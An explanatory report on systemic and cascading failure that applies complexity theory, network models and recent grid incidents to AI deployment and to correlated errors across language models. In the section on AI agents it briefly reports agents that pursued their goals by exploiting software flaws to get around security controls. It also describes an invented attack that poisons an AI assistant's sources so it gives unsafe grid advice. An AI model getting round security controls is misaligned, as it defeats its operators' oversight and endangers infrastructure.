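# AI deployment and the risk of systemic failure in an interconnected world

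## What is a systemic failure, and why are connected systems prone to it?

A systemic failure is a breakdown that stops a whole system, not just one part, from working. A payments system keeps working when one bank closes, although that bank's customers suffer, but it fails when banks in general stop paying one another. Systemic risk is the chance and size of such a breakdown. Sociologists, engineers, economists and physicists study it because power grids, banks, hospitals, ports and data networks now depend on one another across borders.

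Whether an event counts as a systemic failure depends partly on whose needs the system serves. In *Total Systemic Failure?*, Garnett (2018) distinguishes between a system whose parts have stopped interacting and one that has shifted into a state hostile to some of its parts. Either can be a failure for people who rely on the system. Garnett points out that the Earth will have some kind of climate for a very long time, but perhaps not one that supports human life.

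Large breakdowns often begin with a small fault. Early on 28 September 2003, a felled tree knocked out a transmission line between Switzerland and Italy. The electrical failures that followed cut power to 56 million people and stranded hundreds in underground trains, according to Scienceline's *Catastrophic cascades* (2011). This was a cascading failure, in which each broken part causes others to break.

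A problem can reach many parts of a system in two ways. In contagion, a fault passes from one part to another along a link between them, as when a bank defaults and its lenders lose their money. In common exposure, many parts share a dependence or weakness, so one shock hits them all at once. Two hospitals that never exchange a patient may still run short of oxygen on the same day if they buy from the same supplier. Cutting the links between parts can stop contagion, but it doesn't protect parts that share a weakness, which need variety or a spare instead.

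### Normal accidents and their critics

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most influential account of why complicated systems fail. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which involved a newly installed safety device. Operators could have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct and yet misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

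Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable, though rare. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts interact in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. This tends to happen where components sit close together, share connections, feed back into one another and can be monitored only indirectly. The second is tight coupling, which means that the links between parts are so fast and have so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators of a tightly coupled process cannot pause it, reorder its steps or use substitutes that the designers did not provide.

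A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Perrow placed nuclear plants in the dangerous category of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of his book, puts hospitals in the same category but treats most other health care organisations as complex but not tightly coupled.

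The theory implies that safety measures can themselves contribute to accidents, because each added alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. The publisher's account of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Perrow also argued that it is hard to organise control of a system that is both tightly coupled and prone to unexpected interactions, since tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre while unexpected interactions require judgment from the operators closest to them. He wanted societies to abandon, scale back or redesign a technology if the possible damage was great enough.

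Perrow claimed less for the theory than some of his readers have. He did not classify the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He also thought catastrophes were hard to produce. After the Bhopal gas leak, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because each lacked some necessary condition, such as the right wind or a nearby population.

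In 1987, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, made the opposite observation, that a few organisations perform hazardous, complex tasks every day and hardly ever fail. They studied air traffic control, the management of a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers in this tradition credit such high-reliability organisations with deep technical expertise, a preoccupation with what might go wrong, and a readiness to let front-line staff make decisions in a crisis. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954, compared with seven in 2015. Better aircraft and changes in the fleet presumably account for some of that fall, so the figures don't show how much good organisation contributed.

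Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both camps made mistakes. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow's classification predicts accident rates poorly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining, which he ranked as safer, have poor safety records. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling by its accident rate, which would make his argument circular.

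The Berkeley examples do not refute him either, on this view, because the organisations were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. The Berkeley researchers also studied only organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether the practices they observed caused those records. These organisations had unusually stable technology that their staff understood almost completely.

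Leveson and her co-authors also distinguish reliability from safety. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as specified. Deploying the landing legs produced a brief spurious signal, which engineers expected. The software, as specified, interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent. Backup components would not have helped, because duplicates built to the same specification would have behaved the same way. Leveson and her colleagues conclude that redundancy protects against random breakage in loosely coupled systems but offers little against design errors.

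Their criticism seems to me-too theories of inevitability the decisive one, but it leaves Perrow's two variables standing.

 

The criticism refutes the claim that accidents are inevitable in a given industry, but Perrow's two variables, complexity and coupling, do raise risk. Both depend on how a particular system is designed, and engineers can often reduce them, though usually by giving up some efficiency.

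### The arithmetic of a cascade

A single number captures much of how cascades behave. The branching number, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One failure leads on average to R more, each of those leads to another R, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

When R is below one, the terms shrink and the sum comes to 1/(1 − R). With R at 0.5, a single failure leads on average to 2 failures in all, counting the first. With R at 0.9, it leads to 10. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average total only to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. When R is close to one, a change that looks minor can therefore make a system much more dangerous.

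When R is above one, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and the expected total has no limit. With R at 1.5, the tenth round would average about 58 failures. A real cascade eventually stops because it runs out of parts to break or somebody intervenes, though it may also die out early by chance. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 42 per cent of cascades with R at 1.5 die out without intervention. Under the same assumption, about 41 per cent of initial failures cause no further failure when R is 0.9, so a run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that R is low.

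Common exposure adds to the total by raising the number of initial failures. If one shock disables 50 parts at once and R is 0.5, the expected total is 100. The formula assumes that the branches of a cascade grow roughly independently, which is reasonable early on and in networks with few short loops. It becomes less accurate as failures overlap, or when R rises because the surviving parts are carrying more load.

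### Why links both protect and endanger

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that more links between banks can raise or lower the risk of systemic failure, depending on the size of the shock. Economists had long disagreed about the effect of these links. Some held that a bank with many creditors spreads its losses thinly, and others that every additional creditor is another path for contagion.

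In their model, banks lend to one another and invest in projects. Each also owes money to outsiders, such as depositors, who must be paid first. If a project returns too little, the bank must sell it early at a loss, and if that does not raise enough, it defaults on the other banks. For small shocks, the safest arrangement is the complete network, in which each bank spreads its interbank debt equally over all the others. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to a single neighbour. Once shocks pass a certain size, dense connections make the system fragile, and a system of weakly connected groups is more stable.

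In a simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10, and one of them loses 55. It absorbs 10, fails, and leaves its creditors with the remaining 45. If the nine other banks share that equally, each loses 5 and all nine survive. If the banks are instead linked in a ring, where each bank's unabsorbed losses fall on the next, the first neighbour takes the full 45, fails and passes on 35. Five banks fail before the sixth absorbs what is left. If the first loss is 190 instead of 55, equal sharing costs each of the nine other banks 20, twice what it can absorb, and all ten fail. Had the ten banks formed two separate groups of five, the second group would have been unharmed. However, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, this separation leaves depositors and other outside creditors of the failed banks with more of the loss.

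Power grids show a similar pattern. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated two networks whose nodes shed load onto their neighbours when overloaded. Adding some connections between the networks cut the chance of a very large cascade in either one by 70 per cent, because each could pass excess load to the other. Adding more connections beyond an optimal point raised the chance again. Links that protected an individual network also made larger cascades possible across the two combined.

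Dependence between systems is more dangerous than shared load. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks in which every node needs a partner in the other. For example, a power station needs a communication node to control it, and the communication node needs electricity. When some nodes are removed from one network, their partners in the second fail. This breaks the second network into fragments, and the nodes cut off from its main cluster fail too, which causes more failures in the first network.

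A random network with an average of four links per node keeps a connected core until about 75 per cent of its nodes have failed, but an interdependent pair of such networks loses its core at about 39 per cent. The pair also collapses abruptly. Its core still contains about 31 per cent of all nodes just before the threshold and is gone just after it, so operators would see little gradual decline to warn them. Highly connected nodes make a single network robust against random failure, but they make an interdependent pair more vulnerable because each may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

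Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the process with the Italian blackout of 2003, using maps of the real networks but assuming that each Internet server depended on its nearest power station. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, objected that such models omit the purpose of the links. They simulated the Polish grid with more realistic electricity flows, and let a control centre use the communication network to spot overloaded lines and adjust supply and demand. More coupling then made the grid more robust, even when power cuts could disable communication nodes. Coupling did harm only in a version of the model where losing a communication node immediately shut down the power node beside it, a design that industry standards try to avoid. Both results can be right, because coupling can stop a cascade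 when it carries information and control, but will spread one when parts of the system cannot function without it.

### What globalisation adds

Since the 1980s, companies have spread these dependencies around the world. The OECD's *Introduction and Overview* to its study of the pandemic describes supply chains that have become longer and more concentrated. Apple bought inputs for its iPhones from 43 countries, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, held 55 per cent of the semiconductor manufacturing market at the start of 2021. Longer chains create more paths for contagion, and reliance on a few suppliers exposes many firms to the same failure. Firms have also cut the stock they hold and have parts delivered just as they need them. Leslie Willcocks, writing for the LSE, sees this as the tight coupling that Perrow warned about, because a factory with no spare stock stops soon after its supplier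 does.

The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic show how these features combine. Wernli, Böttcher and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *Understanding and governing global systemic crises in the 21st century* and find that in both, a local trigger acted on weaknesses that had built up over years.

The end of a housing boom in the United States triggered the 2008 financial crisis. During the boom, lenders had given mortgages to people likely to default, and complex financial products had spread the resulting losses so widely that nobody knew which banks were exposed. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, banks stopped lending to one another, firms could not borrow, and unemployment rose in many countries. Shared exposure to bad mortgages had left banks vulnerable to contagion, and much of what spread was fear about losses that lenders could not see. Garnett notes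 media reports suggesting that British banks came within hours of switching off their cash machines. Governments prevented a complete collapse at great expense. Support for British banks alone peaked at about £1.16 trillion.

COVID-19 spread by contagion, helped by international travel, through populations that shared a weakness, their lack of immunity. Reported deaths were approaching 7 million by January 2023. The pandemic also damaged trade, education and employment, partly through the measures governments took to slow the virus. The 2008 financial crisis had made the pandemic worse, because the austerity that followed left many European health services short of staff and spare capacity, according to the OECD.

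In the 2008 financial crisis, governments had to restore connections by persuading banks to lend to one another again, whereas in the 2020 pandemic they had to cut connections by closing borders and limiting contact between people. Wernli and colleagues argue that intervention is cheapest in the short period when a disruption is still local, which is also when officials know least about it. Neither crisis destroyed the system it struck, but Wernli and colleagues conclude from the cost of the rescues that societies cannot keep relying on reacting to crises and recovering from them.

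Banks, grid operators, hospitals and software companies are now building artificial intelligence into these same systems, which could change how likely cascading failures are and how large they become. AI could speed up links and remove the pauses in which people catch mistakes, and organisations that rely on similar models may share their weaknesses. It could also detect trouble early enough to contain it, as the control centre did in the Polish simulation. The overall effect depends on whether AI, as people actually deploy it, raises or lowers the branching number, and on how many parts of a system a single fault can reach at once. Tools whose workings people can follow may help them manage the complexity, and pandemic response, where developers have already tried AI against COVID-19, offers a detailed case. The term "systemic risk" also has a separate, legal meaning in European Union AI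 law.

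## How does AI change the complexity and coupling of the systems that use it?

AI can make a system more complex by linking parts that used to be separate and by adding components that behave in ways operators don't expect. It can tighten coupling by speeding up decisions and removing spare capacity. It can also loosen coupling by providing earlier warnings or quicker repairs, which give people more time to contain a fault. Most claims in both directions rest on argument rather than measurement. The best measurements come from the North American power grid, where large groups of data centres have disconnected within seconds at least three times since 2024.

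### New links between sectors

A farm that uses AI to steer machinery or schedule irrigation comes to depend on the data centres, electricity and telecommunications behind it. An outage that used to leave the farmer without email could then interrupt the harvest, and could do so on many farms at once if they use the same service. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz et al., 2021) examines AI in farming, forestry and the use of marine resources, and lists cascading failures among the dangers. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), written for the German Informatics Society, develops the argument, focusing on harms that arise mainly from AI's integration into infrastructure and that spread across sectors. Its farming case study draws on interviews with two experts and is meant to illustrate the problem,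 not to show how common it is.

AI and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on each other, according to *Load-Bearing*, a study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, transport and communications networks, while the data centres that run AI need power, water and telecommunications. The three see a precedent in the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time. A faulty model at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water. The study draws on a year of research, but its central warning is a judgment about where adoption is heading rather than a count of failures.

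*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how such a loop could close if an AI system controlled the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs. A fault in the AI could interrupt the cooling, the data centres would have to shut down, and the AI would then be unavailable to help restore the water. This is the kind of mutual dependence that made the paired networks in Buldyrev's model collapse so abruptly. But it is dangerous only to the extent that the water supply cannot run without the AI, so a utility avoids the loop if its staff can open the valves by hand. Kolt and his colleagues similarly say that AI in closed or weakly connected settings probably poses less severe risks.

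New links can also carry useful information, as they did in the Polish grid simulation. Natarajan's slides on AI for energy infrastructure list uses such as analysing how power and water systems depend on each other and predicting cascades that extreme weather might set off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to give infrastructure operators better tools for detecting cyber threats, but also to introduce new ones. These are intended or expected uses, so they don't show how often AI has stopped a failure from spreading.

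### What happens when data centres leave the grid

Data centres are the clearest case of AI infrastructure disturbing a system it depends on. A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generators must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, steam or water keeps driving the generators as hard as before. The surplus energy speeds up their rotors, which raises the frequency of the supply above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because the lines carry less power and so lose less voltage. Operators have to cut generation and switch off the capacitors that support the voltage. If they are too slow, other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. If that equipment includes power stations, the surplus can turn into a shortage.

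The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, described one such loss in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a transmission line in an area dense with data centres, which press reports placed in Northern Virginia. Automatic controls tried to restore the line three times from each end. This produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, counting the original fault. Each one cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

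Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during such dips. Many battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses it only briefly. But some data centres also had controls that counted disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. On the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid at the same time and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. NERC has compared a loss of this size to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

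Perrow would have recognised this as interactive complexity. It is sensible to restore a line automatically, because many faults clear by themselves, and to count disturbances to protect expensive computers. Every device worked as its designers intended, but the grid's operators had not anticipated how these two responses would combine.

It is less clear how close the region came to a blackout. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that operators had to reduce generation quickly, and that the surplus could have caused blackouts if they had not. NERC's measurements suggest the danger was smaller. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes, and voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal before operators brought it down. NERC concluded that neither was high enough to threaten reliability that evening, but that the risk would grow with the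 number of data centres.

A second loss of data-centre load, in February 2025, was about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. A far larger one followed on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled free from its fitting on a line in Northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a connection overheat. About 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load then moved to backup power, nearly 4 per cent of everything PJM was supplying at the time. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30.

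The 2026 event seems to have combined common exposure with contagion. Many sites reacted to the same voltage dips, and 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected in a first wave. That loss raised the voltage, and PJM says the higher voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. The second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first, which is like a branching number well below one, and no third wave followed. These figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to slightly more than the net drop. The timeline from Dominion Energy, the local utility, shows two more attempts to restore the line in the 15 seconds before the second wave. Those attempts may have caused some of the later disconnections, in which case contagion accounted for less of the second wave.

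Ordinary protection equipment disconnected the load, so the event does not show that an AI model made a bad decision. The data centres involved do conventional computing as well as AI, but AI matters here because it is driving the construction of more of them. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030, so similar protection settings could disconnect a much larger load in a future event.

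The settings can be changed, though. PJM points out that wind and solar equipment used to disconnect too readily during minor disturbances, and that in 2019 the industry agreed voluntary guidelines for staying connected ("ride-through"). Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said after the July event that data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

NERC has moved from advice towards enforceable rules. It surveyed grid companies and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. In May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level and only the third in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In the alert, NERC asks companies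 to model how data centres respond to faults, test sites before connecting them and set up direct communication with the data centres' operators. Companies must report what they have done, but they face no penalty if they take none of these steps.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. In October, the draft rules covered sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first set of standards leaves out minimum ride-through requirements, but NERC expects to add them in 2027. PJM (2026) has proposed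 its own ride-through requirements for January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply, and says they would have reduced the effects of the July disconnection.

### Less time and less slack

The events in Virginia also show how little time people have to intervene once machines react to one another. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warned that large loads could drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency expect AI to spread this problem to tasks that people now perform. Operators have traditionally protected infrastructure on the assumption that decisions happen at human speed and that separate networks stay separate. AI that can call on other software and act on the results weakens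 both assumptions.

Speed can be useful. In July 2026, automatic protection isolated the broken line within two or three cycles of the alternating current (up to 50 milliseconds) each time it short-circuited, which no human could have done in time. Other automatic controls then disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage. Fast automation works well here because engineers know the right response in advance and the equipment can do little else. An AI system that chooses among many possible actions is harder to check beforehand, so its speed is riskier.

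AI forecasting can give people more time to act. Kolt and colleagues note that AI now outperforms people in weather forecasting, and a grid operator who learns of a storm a day earlier has an extra day to bring power stations into service and move repair crews. In *AI for infrastructure resilience*, Deloitte expects similar gains from AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and from early warning systems that shorten recovery. Deloitte sells advice on adopting such systems, and its claims are mostly expectations rather than measured results, but the mechanism is sound because engineers who find a fault early can repair it at a convenient time.

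In computer security, AI speeds up both attack and defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected scholars' arguments for an advantage on either side and considered how AI would change each one. He found no single answer, because AI strengthens some advantages, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged. His assessment rests on these arguments, and he calls it preliminary.

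The effect of better forecasts also depends on what organisations do with them. For example, suppose a food warehouse sells 1,000 crates a day and receives a delivery once a week. Its weekly forecast is typically off by about 1,000 crates (one standard deviation), so it keeps 2,000 spare. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it runs short in about 2 per cent of weeks. If AI halves the error, the manager can halve the spare stock to 1,000 crates without running short more often, but the spare stock will then last one day instead of two if deliveries stop.

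The manager could instead keep all 2,000 crates, and ordinary shortages would fall to about one week in 30,000. The manager can therefore use the same forecast to make the warehouse either leaner or safer. Competition pushes firms towards the lean option, because the saving appears in every year's accounts and the lost protection matters only in a crisis. If many firms make the same choice, a shock that each could once have absorbed will pass along the supply chain. Galaz and colleagues were also concerned about this trade-off between efficiency and resilience.

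Software companies face a similar choice. *Stable, secure, and scalable*, by McKinsey, another consultancy with services to sell, describes AI that moves computing tasks between machines so that they are less likely to fail together, and that reroutes traffic before a server becomes overloaded. Both would loosen coupling. It also describes tools that continually balance availability against cost, so the benefit will depend on how much weight a company gives to each.

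### Components that surprise their operators

Operators can usually work out how a conventional control system will respond to a given reading, but they often can't do this with a large AI model. Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented but realistic case, in which a transmission company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, maintenance records and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. A tired operator accepts the recommendation, which puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software reuses the same false information, which delays the diagnosis. No single step looks disastrous, and the attacker doesn't damage any equipment directly.

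A system under severe stress may be especially hard for AI to interpret. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in infrastructure is designed to handle uncertainty that can be represented statistically, and that cascading failures go beyond what its training assumed. Large cascades are rare, so AI has few real examples to learn from, and each one changes the system as it spreads. Engineers can simulate more examples, but the disagreement between Buldyrev's model and the Polish one shows how much the results depend on assumptions about the links. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that AI should act only within set limits, with people governing the rest.

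In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, applies a similar argument to AI agents that repair live computer systems. He starts from Ashby's Law, the principle that a controller must be more complex if it has to handle more states of a system. An agent that can deal with almost any fault must therefore be very complex, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein points to a recent incident in which AI agents at OpenAI, pursuing their goals, used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls. He expects models to become harder to reason about as they become more capable.

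He predicts that some companies will let agents respond first to system failures and act without asking permission. He expects the agents to fix many faults, but eventually to encounter one they can't fix and make it worse by trying. When people finally step in, they will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done to the system since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

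Boris Tane, whose proposal prompted Hochstein's post, thinks agents can already do most of this work. He wants them to investigate alerts, fix what they can, and call a person only when a problem is new, after assembling the evidence. If that works, faults will last minutes instead of hours and have less time to spread. Tane has a stake in the idea because he founded a company on it, but Hochstein doesn't dispute that agents will succeed in many cases. They disagree about whether an agent will recognise the cases it can't handle, and neither offers data on that.

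Both could turn out to be right, because average downtime could fall while systemic risk rises. If a company had 100 one-hour outages a year, and agents cut 95 of them to five minutes, left four unchanged and turned the last into a three-day failure, total downtime would fall from 100 hours to about 84. Its customers may still be worse off. A hospital or a bank with several hours of backup can get through any number of short outages, but a three-day failure would exhaust its reserves and pass the damage on to those who depend on it.

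### Fewer people and faster changes

People who step in after an agent fails need to know the system well. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for anyone to intervene in time or reverse course. Even where jobs survive, staff who handle only the problems that automation can't solve may lose skill because they get less practice on easier ones. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a warning from before modern AI. Iced-over sensors gave unreliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic. Hochstein cites this crash and those of the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where complex control systems contributed to disaster by behaving unexpectedly.

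Automation has also made flying much safer overall, so these accidents aren't an argument against it. But they suggest that an organisation can't rely on its staff as a fallback unless they regularly practise running the system without the AI. For infrastructure, the loss of skill is still a prediction, but operators could test it by timing how long a shift takes to restore service by hand.

Faster software changes put a different strain on the staff who remain. Suppose a team can carefully review 50 changes a day and receives 40. If AI doubles the number to 80, the team must leave 30 unreviewed, let a queue build up or spend more than a third less time on each. Unless the share of faulty changes halves, more faults will reach the live system. Thapa and colleagues warn that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to check it, and that staff may use unapproved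 tools to write code or diagnose faults. These operators also have few chances to test changes because their systems run continuously.

Unreviewed changes already matter for the power grid. A data centre's owner can change how the site responds to a grid disturbance by altering its settings or converting it from storing data to training AI. The grid company may still be relying on a study of the old setup. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks planners to treat such changes as grounds for a new review.

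AI can also do some of the reviewing and may catch errors that hurried people miss. Kolt and colleagues think that manual review may fail at this scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. One shortcoming is that an AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI programmer may miss the same kinds of errors, a form of monoculture.

Kolt and colleagues draw two broader lessons from complexity theory. Regulators should act early, even with little information, much as Wernli and colleagues concluded about crises in general. They should also revise their rules as systems change. The Virginia disconnections show how hard this is. More than two years passed between the July 2024 event and the first proposals for binding standards, and in that time the largest disconnection grew from about 1,500 megawatts to 3,800.

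## How can one fault bring down many AI systems at once?

One fault can disable many AI systems because they share something, such as a model or a cloud provider (common exposure), or because they act on one another's outputs (contagion). Trouble spreads through banks and power grids in the same two ways. The evidence for common exposure is fairly direct, since language models from different companies give the same wrong answers much more often than they would by guessing at random. The case for contagion between AI agents relies more on mathematical models, which show when a fault would spread but not how often this happens.

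### Why shared errors don't average out

If 100 lenders each misjudge the economy in a different way, their mistakes largely cancel out and total lending is about right. The mistakes cancel less if they are correlated.

Suppose that N systems estimate the same quantity. Each system's error averages zero over time and has a variance of σ², which is the average of the squared error. The correlation between any two systems' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total error is the sum of the N individual variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each system paired with each of the N − 1 others. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

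[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as the number of systems, N, grows, but ρσ² does not depend on N. This second term is the risk floor, the part of the collective error that remains because the systems' errors are correlated.

With 100 systems, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average error is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307, compared with 0.01 if the errors were independent. The typical size of the average error, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore about 0.55 instead of 0.1. Using 1,000 systems would lower the variance only to 0.3007. Errors cancel only slightly better across 100 of these correlated systems than across three independent ones.

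Each system's error behaves like the sum of a private part, which differs between systems, and a shared part, which is the same in all of them. Averaging the systems cancels the private parts, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared part, which is in the same direction for every system. The shared part therefore sets a minimum error, which falls only if the systems become less alike or more accurate.

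Correlation also changes how many systems fail at once. Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI scheduling tools, each of which fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital loses its tool each day, and ten or more lose theirs on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If all the hospitals share one tool that fails for everyone at once, the average is still one hospital a day, but all 100 lose the tool together three or four times a year. A hospital could not detect this difference from its own record, because its tool fails on one day in 100 in both cases.

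### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious way is through a shared base model. A few companies train large general-purpose models and many others build products on them, so a bank's chatbot and a hospital's scheduling tool may run on the same model under different brand names. Researchers call wide reliance on the same or very similar models a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

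Separately built models can also fail together. Developers use similar methods to refine their models' answers. They also train on much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same falsehoods. Even two very different models will both stop if they run in the same cloud data centre and it fails, and both will act on a wrong price if it comes from a data supplier they share.

Insurers have particular reason to worry about this because they rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a loss variance of 1, the variance of the average loss is 0.0001 when the losses are independent. A correlation of only 0.01 between customers' losses raises it to about 0.0101, roughly 100 times as much. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, says natural catastrophes have fairly clear limits in place and time, whereas a flaw in a widely used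 model could cause losses across regions and industries, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*. According to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026), the report distinguishes two forms of common exposure. "Concentration" is when organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. "Correlation" is when systems with no common provider fail alike because their data, design or decision logic is similar. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that a company that buys AI from several suppliers protects itself against the failure of any one of them, but the products may still depend on the same underlying model or cloud.

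The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover to systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can estimate well in advance. Zurich recommends that companies trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can override the AI or switch to an alternative. It also treats the insurance market as a possible early warning, because rising premiums and new exclusions may mean insurers no longer think they can manage a risk. In August 2026, there was little sign of new exclusions. Insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

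The report draws on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with specialists outside the insurer. It records what these people think could go wrong, but does not measure how often AI systems fail together or what such failures cost.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models guessing at random among them would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, 12,032 questions and usually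 more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random guessing.

Part of this agreement came from shared origins, as other researchers had suspected in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which studied whether shared components lead to the same outcomes for the same people. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and having the same architecture by about 8. Accuracy also raised agreement. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models, while having the same developer added only about 2 points. Buying from different companies may therefore provide less variety if they all sell very capable models.

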